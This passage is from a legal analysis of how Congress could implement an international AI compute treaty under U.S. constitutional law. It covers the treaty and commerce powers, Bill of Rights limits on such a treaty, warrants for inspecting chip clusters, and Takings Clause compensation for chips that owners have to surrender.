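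The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Ricky Park* (2019). Prosecutors accused Park, an English teacher, of abusing a boy in Vietnam and producing child pornography there. A trial judge dismissed the charge, holding that Congress had no power to punish such conduct in a foreign country. The appeals court reinstated the charge, holding that a statute carrying out a treaty is valid if it is "rationally related" to the treaty's goals, and that Congress can choose any means that are convenient or useful.

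The protocol did not specifically mention abuse without payment, but the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could punish it to close gaps, since payment can be hard to prove and a known gap might attract offenders. The court stressed that the protocol set what countries must do "as a minimum", which made it "a floor, not a ceiling". It dismissed Scalia's view in a sentence, saying "that is not the law" under *Holland*.

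The court recognised two limits. A statute must be plainly adapted to a legitimate treaty, so the government cannot defend a doubtful law by pointing to a "tangentially related" treaty. The statute must also respect the Constitution's prohibitions. Judge Thomas Griffith agreed that *Holland* controlled the case but noted that it had attracted criticism.

In *United States v. Micky Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit reluctantly reached the same result. Rife had moved from Kentucky to Cambodia, where he taught at a primary school and abused two pupils. The panel held that the power to regulate foreign commerce did not cover his crimes, because they involved no trade and he had stopped travelling years before. It upheld his conviction under the treaty power "based on Supreme Court precedent alone", then criticised that precedent at length. It warned that a treaty on climate change or infectious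 diseases might let Congress regulate virtually any conduct. In *Congress's Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022), the Congressional Research Service read the opinion as inviting the Supreme Court to reconsider the doctrine, but the Court declined to hear Rife's appeal.

In February 2025, the Third Circuit upheld a similar conviction in *United States of America v. Corrigan Clay* (2025) and stated that *Holland* "remains good law". Clay argued that Holmes's sentence about the statute's validity was dictum, but the court answered that it was the main, if not the only, justification for the statute. Judge David Porter agreed that *Holland* controlled the case but thought it had undermined the Constitution's system of limited powers. He joined other judges in asking the Supreme Court to clarify it.

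For chips, these cases suggest that Congress could go somewhat beyond the treaty's text. If the treaty covered clusters above 16 H100s, Congress could probably require owners of smaller clusters to register too, because someone might split a large cluster to evade the treaty. Negotiators could strengthen that argument by describing the threshold as a minimum. A statute that used the treaty to regulate ordinary laptops or every use of AI at work would be harder to justify.

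The treaty's wording would also have to be reasonably specific. In *United States v. Nagarwala*, a federal trial judge in Michigan struck down a ban on female genital mutilation that prosecutors had defended partly by citing a human rights treaty that promises children protection in general terms. *Department of Justice Declines to Defend the Constitutionality of a Statute* (2020) reports that the judge also rejected the commerce power as a basis for the ban, and that an appeals court dismissed the government's appeal in September 2019. Just Security's *Female Genital Mutilation and the Treaty Power* argues that he applied the right test but badly misread the treaty. Even if he did, the case shows that it is risky to base a detailed criminal law on a general promise. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would be an even weaker basis because it is not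 a treaty and contains no duty concerning chips.

### The commerce power over chips

Congress might not need *Holland*, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce with foreign countries and among the states. Since *United States v. Lopez* (1995), courts have sorted the power over interstate commerce into three categories: the channels of commerce, such as roads and networks; its instruments, and the people or things moving in it; and economic activities that substantially affect it. A cloud company that rents computing time to customers across the country engages in interstate commerce by any modern definition.

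A university that bought three servers years ago and uses them only for its own research is a harder case. The closest precedent is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which two Californians wanted to grow or obtain marijuana for their own medical use, as state law allowed, and had no plans to sell it. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal drug law could still apply to them. Congress was regulating a national market, and home-grown marijuana could easily end up in that market. Because officials would struggle to tell local marijuana from marijuana grown elsewhere, an exemption might leave a "gaping hole" in the law. The Court required only that Congress have a rational basis for thinking that home growers affected the market, not proof that they did.

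The reasoning in *Raich* applies well to AI chips, which are interchangeable goods with an established market. A university could sell its servers or rent them out at short notice, or connect them to other machines over a network without moving them. An inspector outside the building could not tell academic work from a paid training run. If Congress restricted only commercial clusters, developers would have an obvious reason to work through universities.

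It would not matter that Congress was mainly worried about safety rather than trade. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to keep the channels of commerce free from what it called "immoral and injurious uses", and on that basis upheld the 1964 ban on racial discrimination in hotels. Congress should avoid a short, stand-alone ban on possession. *Lopez* struck down a law against carrying guns near schools, partly because the law was not part of a larger regulation of economic activity. A chip statute that also covered manufacture, imports, sales and hosting would look much more like the drug law in *Raich*.

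Congress could further protect the statute by limiting it to clusters containing a chip that has crossed a state or national border. The federal ban on gun possession by felons contains a similar condition. In *Rife*, the Sixth Circuit discussed that ban while rejecting the government's argument about foreign travel. It reasoned that travelling abroad did not make everything an American did afterwards a matter of commerce, but that a gun is different because it is itself "part of the trade". A chip is part of the trade in the same way. Almost every advanced AI chip has crossed a border on its way to its owner, so the condition would exempt hardly anyone.

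Chip owners would get little help from the 2012 case about the health insurance mandate, in which five justices accepted that Congress can regulate commerce but cannot force people to take part in it. The mandate applied to people who had not bought insurance, whereas the owners have already bought their chips and are using them. If the government acquired the surrendered hardware, Congress could also rely on its long-recognised power to take property, with payment, when that is useful for carrying out its other powers.

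*Raich* has critics too. Thomas dissented, and the *Rife* panel argued that in the eighteenth century "commerce" meant trade and transport, not manufacturing or farming. Under that definition, Congress could regulate the sale and import of chips but perhaps not a laboratory's private use of chips it already owned. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, urged the Supreme Court to take a case in which it could narrow both the commerce power and the Necessary and Proper Clause. If the Court narrowed them, *Holland* would be an unreliable fallback, because judges who favour a narrow commerce power often distrust *Holland* as well.

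Another advantage of the commerce power is that it does not depend on the treaty. If China withdrew and the treaty ended, owners could argue that a statute resting only on *Holland* had lost its constitutional basis, but a statute based on the commerce power would remain valid until Congress repealed it. Congress would also want to rely on the commerce power if it had approved the agreement by ordinary statute, because *Holland* concerned an Article II treaty and may not cover other agreements. Congress does not have to choose between the two powers in advance. *Park* and *Clay* each upheld the same statute on both grounds, and courts do not require Congress to name the power it is using.

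### The wording *Bond* would require

Under *Bond*, a court may decline to apply a statute to people its words literally cover. The rule protects the states' ordinary authority over local crime, so it would apply with less force to chips, which states have not traditionally controlled. Still, a court might hesitate to read a statute literally if that produced results Congress seemed unlikely to have wanted.

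One possible example is the MIRI draft's rule that networked chips count as one cluster, wherever they are. Suppose five small laboratories in different states each own four H100s and connect them for a joint project. Together the chips exceed the threshold, and each laboratory might be committing a federal crime by keeping its own server. If the statute merely copied the treaty's definition, a judge could doubt that Congress meant to send the laboratories' directors to prison. In *Bond*, the prosecution failed even though the 1998 Act closely followed the convention's definition of a chemical weapon.

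Congress could prevent the problem by stating who must do what. The statute should give the threshold number of chips and say that it covers private persons, universities, non-commercial use, and clusters that never leave one state. It should also say when the owner of part of a networked cluster is liable and whether that person has to know about the other parts. An express exemption for small devices would also help by showing that Congress had considered how far the law should reach. A clear threshold as high as 16 H100s would make it hard to compare the covered hardware to household chemicals.

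Surrender would also affect property and contract rights, which are mostly governed by state law. A lender may have a claim on the servers as security for a loan, and a data centre may have leased them to someone else. Congress should specify what happens to these claims and which state laws the statute overrides. Otherwise a court might rely on *Bond* to leave existing state rules in place wherever the federal text is vague.

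### Orders to state officials

Small clusters would be easier to find with help from the states. State regulators can obtain records from electricity companies, local officials issue building permits, and local police officers far outnumber federal agents. Congress can ask for this help but generally cannot order it.

Congress can regulate private citizens directly, but it cannot commandeer a state's legislature or executive officers to do so. The Supreme Court developed this rule in two cases. *New York v. United States* (1992) concerned a law that required states to take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal. The Court held that Congress could not force states either to regulate the waste or to take it over. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a requirement that local law enforcement officers run background checks on handgun buyers.

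A statute that told county sheriffs to search for covered clusters would be very close to the one in *Printz*. One that made states take title to surrendered chips and store them would resemble the law in *New York*. Federal officers would have to find and store the hardware, or Congress would have to pay states that volunteered to do it. Congress could attach conditions to grants, as long as the terms were clear and the sums were not so large that states had no real choice.

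Supporters of a broad treaty power might argue that the ban on commandeering does not apply to laws that carry out treaties. The ban, like the limit Missouri proposed in *Holland*, comes from the Constitution's structure rather than its express words, and Scalia admitted in *Printz* that no text addressed the precise question. Supporters could also point to the consular notification duty in *Medellín* as a practical example, since it falls largely on local police. But the Supreme Court has never recognised an exception for treaties, and some of the justices who developed the ban were among *Holland*'s strongest critics, so drafters of a chip statute would be unwise to rely on one.

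*Printz* left open whether Congress can require state officials simply to hand over records, so a law requiring them to give federal inspectors a list of large electricity users might survive. Congress could avoid the dispute by getting the same data from the electricity companies.

Public universities would not be exempt just because they belong to a state. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld limits on the sale of drivers' personal information that applied to both state agencies and private companies. Those limits regulated the states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate anyone else. An order to surrender clusters could apply to the University of California on the same terms as to Stanford.

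States could refuse to help enforce the federal statute but could not obstruct it. If a state passed a law against removing servers from its data centres, the federal statute would override it. State judges would also have to apply the statute in cases before them, because the Supremacy Clause expressly binds them and *Printz* distinguished them from sheriffs.

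## Why a treaty cannot override constitutional rights

The Tenth Amendment would give chip owners little help against a compute treaty, because under *Holland* the states have already given up the power to make treaties. The Bill of Rights would help them more, because any treaty or statute requiring surrender has to respect individual rights, including the rights to a jury, to freedom from unreasonable searches and to payment for property the government takes. The leading authority is *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a murder case in which only four justices joined the reasoning on treaties. It did not concern property, so extending it to a company's servers requires further argument.

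### The Bricker Amendment

Even prominent lawyers once doubted that treaties had to respect the Bill of Rights. In April 1952 John Foster Dulles, who became Secretary of State the following year, told a meeting of lawyers in Louisville that treaties could cut across it. Senator Bricker's supporters, who feared that United Nations agreements on human rights would change American law without a vote in the House, emphasized the remark. Bricker wanted to reverse *Holland* and have the Constitution provide expressly that a conflicting treaty has no force.

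Bricker's own text failed in the Senate by 42 votes to 50. A milder version by Walter George of Georgia would not have overturned *Holland*. It would have voided any treaty or other international agreement that conflicted with the Constitution, and it would have let executive agreements become domestic law only through an act of Congress. On 26 February 1954 the Senate voted 60 to 31 for it, one vote short of the two thirds an amendment needs.

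President Eisenhower had been willing to accept the part of the proposed Bricker Amendment that would have voided any treaty provision conflicting with the Constitution. In 1957, three years after the Senate rejected the amendment, four Supreme Court justices concluded in *Reid v. Covert* that the Constitution already contained that rule.

### Two courts-martial

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed her husband, an army officer, at a post in Japan. Both women were civilians, but military law extended to "all persons" accompanying the forces abroad. Courts-martial convicted them of murder and sentenced them to life in prison, despite evidence that Smith was insane. A military appeals court overturned Covert's conviction because of errors concerning her insanity defence. She was awaiting a second court-martial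 in Washington when her lawyers asked a civilian court to free her. Smith's father brought a similar case in West Virginia, where she was in prison.

Part of the government's argument was that the law on courts-martial was necessary and proper for carrying out its agreements with the host countries, even though courts-martial have no civilian jury. Under a 1942 executive agreement, Britain had given American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes committed in Britain by American servicemen and their dependents, and the United States had agreed to try and punish the offenders. The United States had a similar arrangement with Japan.

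In June 1956 the Supreme Court upheld both trials, reasoning that Americans tried abroad by their own government for crimes committed there had no right to a jury. The Court then reheard the cases and, in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), withdrew its 1956 rulings and held, six to two, that both women must go free. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the new majority who had voted to uphold the trials in 1956.

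Justice Black wrote that the obvious answer to the argument from the agreements was that no agreement with another country can give any branch of government power that is "free from the restraints of the Constitution".

Black read the Supremacy Clause as requiring treaties to comply with the Constitution, although its wording could suggest otherwise. Federal statutes are supreme if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties only need to be made "under the Authority of the United States". Black explained that the framers chose this wording to keep older treaties in force, especially the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. Those treaties predated the Constitution, so they could not have been made in pursuance of it.

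Black added two arguments from the structure of the Constitution. First, if the President and the Senate could set aside a constitutional prohibition by treaty, they could in effect amend the Constitution without following its amendment procedure. Second, a later statute can override a treaty, and that statute must obey the Constitution, so Black thought it would be "completely anomalous" if the treaty did not have to. He noted that the cases involved executive agreements, which could not rank higher than treaties.

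Supporters of a compute treaty might reply that no court has faced a threat to human survival. Black considered the argument from necessity in general terms, and wrote that if the government could no longer meet its foreign commitments within the Constitution, the country could amend it. He noted that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify each of the 22 amendments made by then.

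### The authority of Black's opinion

*Reid* has no majority holding on treaties, because only Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justices Douglas and William Brennan joined Black's opinion. Justices Felix Frankfurter and Harlan agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the military could not try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime. Neither based his vote on a limit to the treaty power. Both thought that the rights of Americans abroad could depend on local circumstances, and Harlan was not ready to rule out courts-martial for lesser crimes. Justice Clark, dissenting with Justice Harold Burton, denied that the cases concerned the relationship between treaties and the Constitution.

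The narrower opinions in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) would do little to help the government compel the surrender of chips. Frankfurter and Harlan were concerned with trials in foreign countries, where assembling a jury might be impractical. An order to a data centre in Virginia would not raise that problem. *In re Ross* (1891), the most awkward earlier case for Black, would help the government little for the same reason. Black called it "a relic from a different era", and it also concerned a trial abroad, in which the Court let an American consul in Japan try a sailor for murder without a jury under a treaty.

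Black's principle was much older than his opinion. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a French citizen to inherit land in Washington from an American under a treaty. The Court described the treaty power broadly, but added that nobody would claim it could "authorize what the Constitution forbids". This remark was dictum, since the treaty violated no one's rights, but Black quoted it as an example of the Court regularly recognising the principle.

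A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the principle that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to protest outside the Soviet embassy with signs, including one demanding the release of the dissident Andrei Sakharov. The city defended the law by citing the United States' duty under international law to protect the dignity of diplomats.

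Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, quoted Black's sentence about agreements with foreign nations. She concluded that an interest does not justify restricting speech merely because international law recognises it. She left open whether international law could ever affect the analysis, and struck down the ban on signs because a narrower federal law showed that the city did not need it. The result therefore did not depend on Black's principle alone, but a majority had now endorsed his sentence. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaties*, part of a guide to the Constitution from a conservative research organisation, states the rule without qualification and cites only *Reid* for it.

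### States' powers and individual rights

Black wrote that *Holland* did not help the government because the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution. He added that the case had concerned only the Tenth Amendment, which is no barrier to a valid treaty.

The right to a jury limits even powers that the federal government undoubtedly has. Congress can punish murder on federal land, for example, but a civilian defendant still has a right to a jury trial. Similarly, proof that AI chips are a proper subject for a treaty would defeat a state's objection under *Holland*, but it would not justify searching a company's premises without a warrant.

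States also have some political protection that private companies lack, because their senators vote on every Article II treaty. But limits on federal power can protect individuals too. In 2011, at an earlier stage of Carol Anne Bond's case, the Supreme Court allowed her to argue that the chemical weapons statute intruded on Pennsylvania's powers. A chip owner could make the same kind of argument, although it would probably fail under *Holland*.

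### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of property "without due process of law". Due process usually requires the government to tell owners what it plans to do and give them a fair chance to respond.

Owners could not insist on individual hearings about whether the treaty was wise. In a 1915 case about a general rise in property valuations in Denver, the Supreme Court held that officials need not hear each person affected by a rule that applies to a large group. But whether a particular company owns a covered cluster depends on facts about that company. It might dispute how many chips it has, or whether a network link makes two small sets into one large one. A treaty that let an international body settle such disputes without giving the owner a chance to answer would be open to challenge.

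Courts decide how much procedure is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, whether extra safeguards would help, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. For a simple chip count, an exchange of letters might be enough. An order to switch off a data centre because inspectors could not verify its work would need more procedure, since the owner could lose a lot of income over a disputed technical judgement.

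The government must normally hold a hearing before it takes property, but there are exceptions. In 1974 the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have moved or hidden it. In 1993 it required a hearing before the government seized a house, which could not be moved. Servers are more like the yacht, especially in small numbers, so the government could probably freeze an owner's chips immediately if it held a prompt hearing afterwards. Immediate removal from a large data centre would be harder to justify, because the owner could hardly empty it unnoticed and the treaty itself allowed 120 days.

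A real emergency would strengthen the government's case. In 1981 the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop dangerous mining operations immediately, because the operators could get a quick review afterwards. A chip statute could likewise let inspectors act immediately when they believe a prohibited training run is under way, with the same quick review afterwards.

### Searching for undeclared chips

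Inspectors looking for hidden clusters would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant. The amendment covers business premises as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his warehouse without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant too.

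For routine inspections, however, the Court accepts an administrative warrant. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the owner has broken the law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared plants and for challenge inspections, in which one country asks international inspectors to visit a place it suspects of a violation. In 1997 the Senate made warrants a condition of its consent to the convention, and Congress wrote the requirement into the 1998 implementing Act. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant that is based on probable cause and describes the place and the things sought.

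A compute treaty could easily use administrative warrants for registered clusters, but hidden clusters would be harder to inspect. Suppose China claimed that an American firm was concealing sixty H100s but withheld its evidence to protect a spy. An American judge could not find probable cause on the accusation alone, so the inspectors might not be allowed in.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection must provide the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. If it cannot provide full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. A compute treaty without a similar clause could put the United States in breach whenever a judge refused a warrant.

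Investigators could gather some evidence without entering a building. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the government did not need a warrant to photograph an industrial plant from the air. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police did need one to use a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. Thermal images of a suspected data centre would fall between the two cases, but the building's industrial use would favour the government. Electricity records could provide further evidence for a warrant.

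Permanent monitoring would be harder to fit into this system, because inspection warrants normally authorise a visit, whereas the MIRI draft allows for resident inspectors and cameras. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI data centres have no comparable history of regulation, so Congress would do better to require a licence to operate a covered cluster, with monitoring as a condition, as it does for nuclear plants. Owners could still challenge conditions that went beyond what verification needed.

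The register of chips could also violate individual owners' privilege against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun when registering it would have incriminated him. Someone who had missed the deadline for declaring a cluster could make the same argument. Congress could avoid the problem by barring prosecutors from using the registration against the owner, as it later did for guns. Companies could not make this argument, because they do not have the privilege.

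### From jury trial to property

*Reid* did not concern property, but there are good reasons to apply its rule to the Takings Clause. One of the rights Black enforced, the right to a grand jury indictment for serious crimes, is in the same sentence of the Fifth Amendment as the right to compensation. Black also rejected "picking and choosing" among the Constitution's prohibitions, and two of the cases he cited as examples of courts limiting the government outside the continental United States were about just compensation. Justice Chase had also relied on the Takings Clause in *Ware*, when he wrote that the debtors injured by the peace treaty deserved payment.

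Unlike the women's trials, which were unlawful because they lacked a jury, a taking for public use is lawful if the government pays. A treaty would therefore not violate the Takings Clause merely by requiring surrender. If it also denied compensation, *Reid* would support the owners' claim to be paid, but would not necessarily let them keep their chips.

The closest case about property is the US Court of Claims' *Seery v. United States* (1955). Maria Jeritza Seery, who had become an American citizen, owned a villa in Austria. The US Army took it over in 1945 as a rest centre for officers and kept it for about two years. When she returned in 1948, she found the house damaged and most of her belongings gone, and she sued for compensation.

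The government argued that a 1947 executive agreement had already dealt with her claim. The United States had paid Austria about 308 million schillings, or roughly $15 million, to settle obligations that American forces had incurred there, and Austria had promised to handle claims like hers. The court rejected this defence, saying it had "no doubt" that an executive agreement "cannot impair Constitutional rights". Congress had consented to such lawsuits by statute, and the court also thought it would be incongruous if the executive could cancel that consent without Congress.

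In the villa case, the government had taken physical control of an American's property, as it would with surrendered chips. But the court expressly left open what would happen under a Senate-approved treaty. Two years later, Black's opinion in *Reid* filled that gap by treating executive agreements and treaties alike. In 1958, in a second *Seery v. United States*, the U.S. Court of Claims confirmed its earlier ruling and awarded the owner $11,000.

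In its 1955 opinion, the U.S. Court of Claims also thought Congress could probably defeat the Takings Clause right to compensation in practice by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. It cited its own decision in *Hannevig v. United States*. In that case, the government had taken a Norwegian's contract for new ships, and a ratified treaty with Norway sent his claim to diplomatic negotiations. The court held that this ended his right to sue.

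A compute treaty might try to do the same to American owners, but *Hannevig* would only weakly support this. The Norwegian in that case had a foreign government to negotiate for him, while an American company would be seeking payment from its own government, the one that took its chips. The company could also cite *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision that treated the Constitution itself as requiring compensation for a taking.

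If the treaty did not mention lawsuits, the government might rely on an existing statute that keeps claims that depend on treaties out of the Court of Federal Claims. In *S.N.T. Fratelli Gondrand*, the old Court of Claims read that statute to cover only claims in which the right to payment itself comes from a treaty. A chip owner's right to compensation would come from the Fifth Amendment, even if a treaty was the reason for the taking.

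## Whether surrender under a treaty is a taking that must be paid for

An owner with a right to sue still has to show that the government took something. That should be easy if the owner loses the chips outright. It is harder if the chips stay in private hands under tight limits. In either case, the government could claim one of several exceptions to its duty to pay.

### The raisin case

The leading decision on movable property is the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a federal programme to stabilise raisin prices, growers in some years had to give the government part of their crop free of charge. The share was 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. A government committee took title to the raisins and could export them, give them away or otherwise dispose of them. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to take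 part and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

Eight of the nine justices agreed that the programme took the growers' property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". The government had argued that the growers lost little because they would share any profit left after the committee's sales. Roberts answered that when the government physically appropriates property, a court does not ask how much of its value the owner keeps. Any money the owner gets back only reduces what the government owes.

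The government also argued that the Hornes had chosen to be in the raisin business and could have sold their grapes for wine. Roberts rejected this because selling one's own produce is not a benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of the crop. By the same reasoning, Congress could not avoid payment by requiring a company to surrender half its chips as a condition of a licence to run the rest. Roberts distinguished a 1984 case in which pesticide makers had to disclose safety data to get a permit, because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. Government lawyers would reply that AI chips are more like pesticides, but the pesticide makers gave up information and kept their goods.

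### Public use

The Takings Clause covers property taken "for public use", and an owner might argue that destroying chips does not put them to any use. That argument would help the owner more than a claim for compensation, because a taking without a public use is unlawful even if the government pays.

An objection that the surrender is not for "public use", as the Fifth Amendment requires, would probably fail. The Supreme Court has long treated a public purpose as enough. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it ruled five to four that the city could take private homes for a redevelopment expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. Keeping a treaty promise and preventing a catastrophe are more conventional public purposes. Even Justice O'Connor, who dissented in *Kelo*, accepted takings that end a harmful use of property.

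Justice Thomas takes a narrower view. In his *Horne* concurrence, he wrote that the government must actually use the property or give the public a legal right to use it, and he doubted that handing raisins to exporters and foreign governments qualified. Chips that the government crushed or shipped abroad might fail his test, but no other justice joined his opinion.

### Surrender, relocation and monitoring

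An owner who had to deliver working chips and lost title would have almost the same claim as the Hornes, and would very probably win unless one of the government's defences applied. The claim would be slightly less certain if the law required owners to destroy the chips themselves, because the government would then acquire nothing, but the owner would still lose every right in the hardware. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took title to unfinished Navy boats, which made suppliers' liens on them unenforceable. The Supreme Court held that destroying the value of the liens was enough to require payment.

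Relocation is harder to classify because the owner keeps title and can use the chips remotely. But the Supreme Court found a taking without a transfer of title in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), where the government had taken over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike but left the company's managers to run it. In *Horne*, some of the reserved raisins stayed in the packers' own buildings, and Roberts relied on the government's possession and control of them. An owner whose servers sat in a federal building under federal guard could cite both cases. Remote access would reduce the compensation owed but would not defeat the claim.

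The takings claim would be much weaker if owners could choose among licensed private data centres and negotiate their own terms. The rule would then resemble a safety law about where companies may store explosives. Drafters who want to limit the cost of relocation therefore have a reason to leave hosting to private companies.

Owners whose chips stayed in place would have the weakest claim to payment for the hardware, but they might have a claim to payment for the presence of inspectors and their equipment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Resident inspectors would stay much longer. But the Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that are a condition of a licence, and gave inspections of nuclear material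 as an example. Requiring a licence for covered clusters would therefore help the government defend inspections under the Takings Clause as well as the Fourth Amendment.

If inspectors fixed a tamper-proof camera to a server rack, that might also be a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law required a landlord to accept a cable company's equipment on her roof. The equipment took up very little space, but the Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking. The Court suggested that the result could be different if the landlord owned the equipment, as she would own a smoke detector that the building code required. Congress could use that distinction by requiring operators to buy and install approved cameras themselves.

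Courts would judge limits on how the chips run under the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The government took your property without buying it* calls a balancing test without a clear threshold "a litigation tax". It also criticises the firmer rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which requires payment when a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use, but not when property falls in value from $2 million to $400,000.

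An order to power chips off would be the most expensive kind of monitoring, and the precedents conflict on whether the government would have to compensate owners. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation, partly because officials had never taken possession of the mines. In *Lucas*, the Court also warned that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, but it qualified the warning by referring to goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Most data-centre chips earn money by running, so their owners could argue that the warning does not apply.

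The length of the shutdown would matter too. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value afterwards. Chips would not recover theirs. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so 32 months without power could use up most of it. An owner whose chips were shut down for that long would have a reasonable claim, though a less certain one than an owner who had to surrender the chips.

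### Settlements with foreign governments

If owners sought compensation for surrendered chips, the government might argue that a compute treaty is a bargain with other countries and that the government does not owe compensation for private losses from such bargains. Its best authority is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Belk v. United States* (1988). The Federal Circuit hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, where most chip owners would have to sue, so its precedents bind that court.

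The plaintiffs were thirteen Americans whom Iran had held hostage in the Tehran embassy and the wives of two hostages. The agreement that freed the hostages barred the plaintiffs from suing Iran, so they asked the United States to pay what they could have won.

The Federal Circuit ruled against them. It assumed that their right to sue was property, but found that the government had not physically invaded anything. The agreement mainly benefited the hostages, who went free the day after the United States signed it. Presidents had often given up citizens' claims in similar settlements, so this one was not novel or unexpected. The court also thought that whether President Carter could have obtained better terms was a political question, unsuitable for judges.

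The Federal Circuit kept this rule after *Horne* in *Alimanestianu v. United States* (2018). Mihai Alimanestianu, an American, died in the 1989 bombing of UTA Flight 772, which the State Department concluded Libya had sponsored. His family won a judgment of about $1.3 billion against Libya, but the United States settled all such claims and had the judgment vacated. His estate received $10 million and each of his four children $200,000. The family sued the United States for the difference, arguing that after *Horne* the government had to pay for whatever it took. The court answered that *Horne* concerned "entirely domestic, tangible property", not "property entangled with international considerations".

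Both sides in a chip case could quote that passage. Government lawyers would argue that a treaty with China had entangled the chips with foreign policy. The owners have the better argument, which is that a server in Virginia is domestic and tangible. The family's claim depended on relations between governments from the start. Libya was immune from such lawsuits when the bomb went off, Congress lifted the immunity only in 1996, and the family had little prospect of collecting the money. A company that spent $500,000 on sixteen H100s bought equipment that already worked without any foreign government's cooperation.

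The other reasons in *Belk* do not apply well to AI chips either. Chip owners would benefit from avoiding a disaster, but so would everyone else, whereas the agreement in *Belk* was meant to help the hostages in particular. A judge also would not have to decide whether the President had negotiated well, because an owner could accept every term of the treaty and ask only for the value of the chips.

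The Supreme Court has not adopted the *Belk* rule. In *Dames & Moore*, it left open whether the company had suffered a taking. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the government must pay when it uses a few people's claims as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy. In *Seery*, the old Court of Claims ordered payment, despite an international settlement, to a citizen whose house the government had occupied.

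Judge Bennett, concurring in *Belk*, would also have dismissed the case under the statute that bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing claims that depend on a treaty. He read the statute more broadly than the court did in *S.N.T. Fratelli Gondrand*, treating the hostages' constitutional claim as dependent on the agreement. The statute applies only "[e]xcept as otherwise provided by Act of Congress", so Congress could remove this obstacle with one sentence in the implementing legislation.

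### Destruction in wartime

A President who regarded superintelligence as a threat to national survival might compare surplus chips to the oil terminals in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). When Japan attacked in December 1941, several oil companies owned terminals in Manila's Pandacan district. The US Army used some of their supplies, then blew up the terminals as Japanese troops approached the city. After the war, the government paid for the fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

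The Court held, seven to two, that the government owed nothing more. The Army had destroyed the terminals to keep the enemy from using them, and Chief Justice Vinson treated the loss as a consequence of war for which the Constitution does not require compensation. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented, arguing that the public should pay when the government sacrifices one person's property for the common good.

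Government lawyers could argue that *Caltex* is about urgent danger, of which an invading army is only one example. Scher and colleagues note that other agreements might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. Lower courts have also excused governments from paying for destruction in peacetime emergencies. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), police in Texas wrecked a woman's house while trying to reach an armed fugitive inside. A federal appeals court held that the city did not have to pay under the Takings Clause, because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm. When the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2024, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, called the issue important and unresolved.

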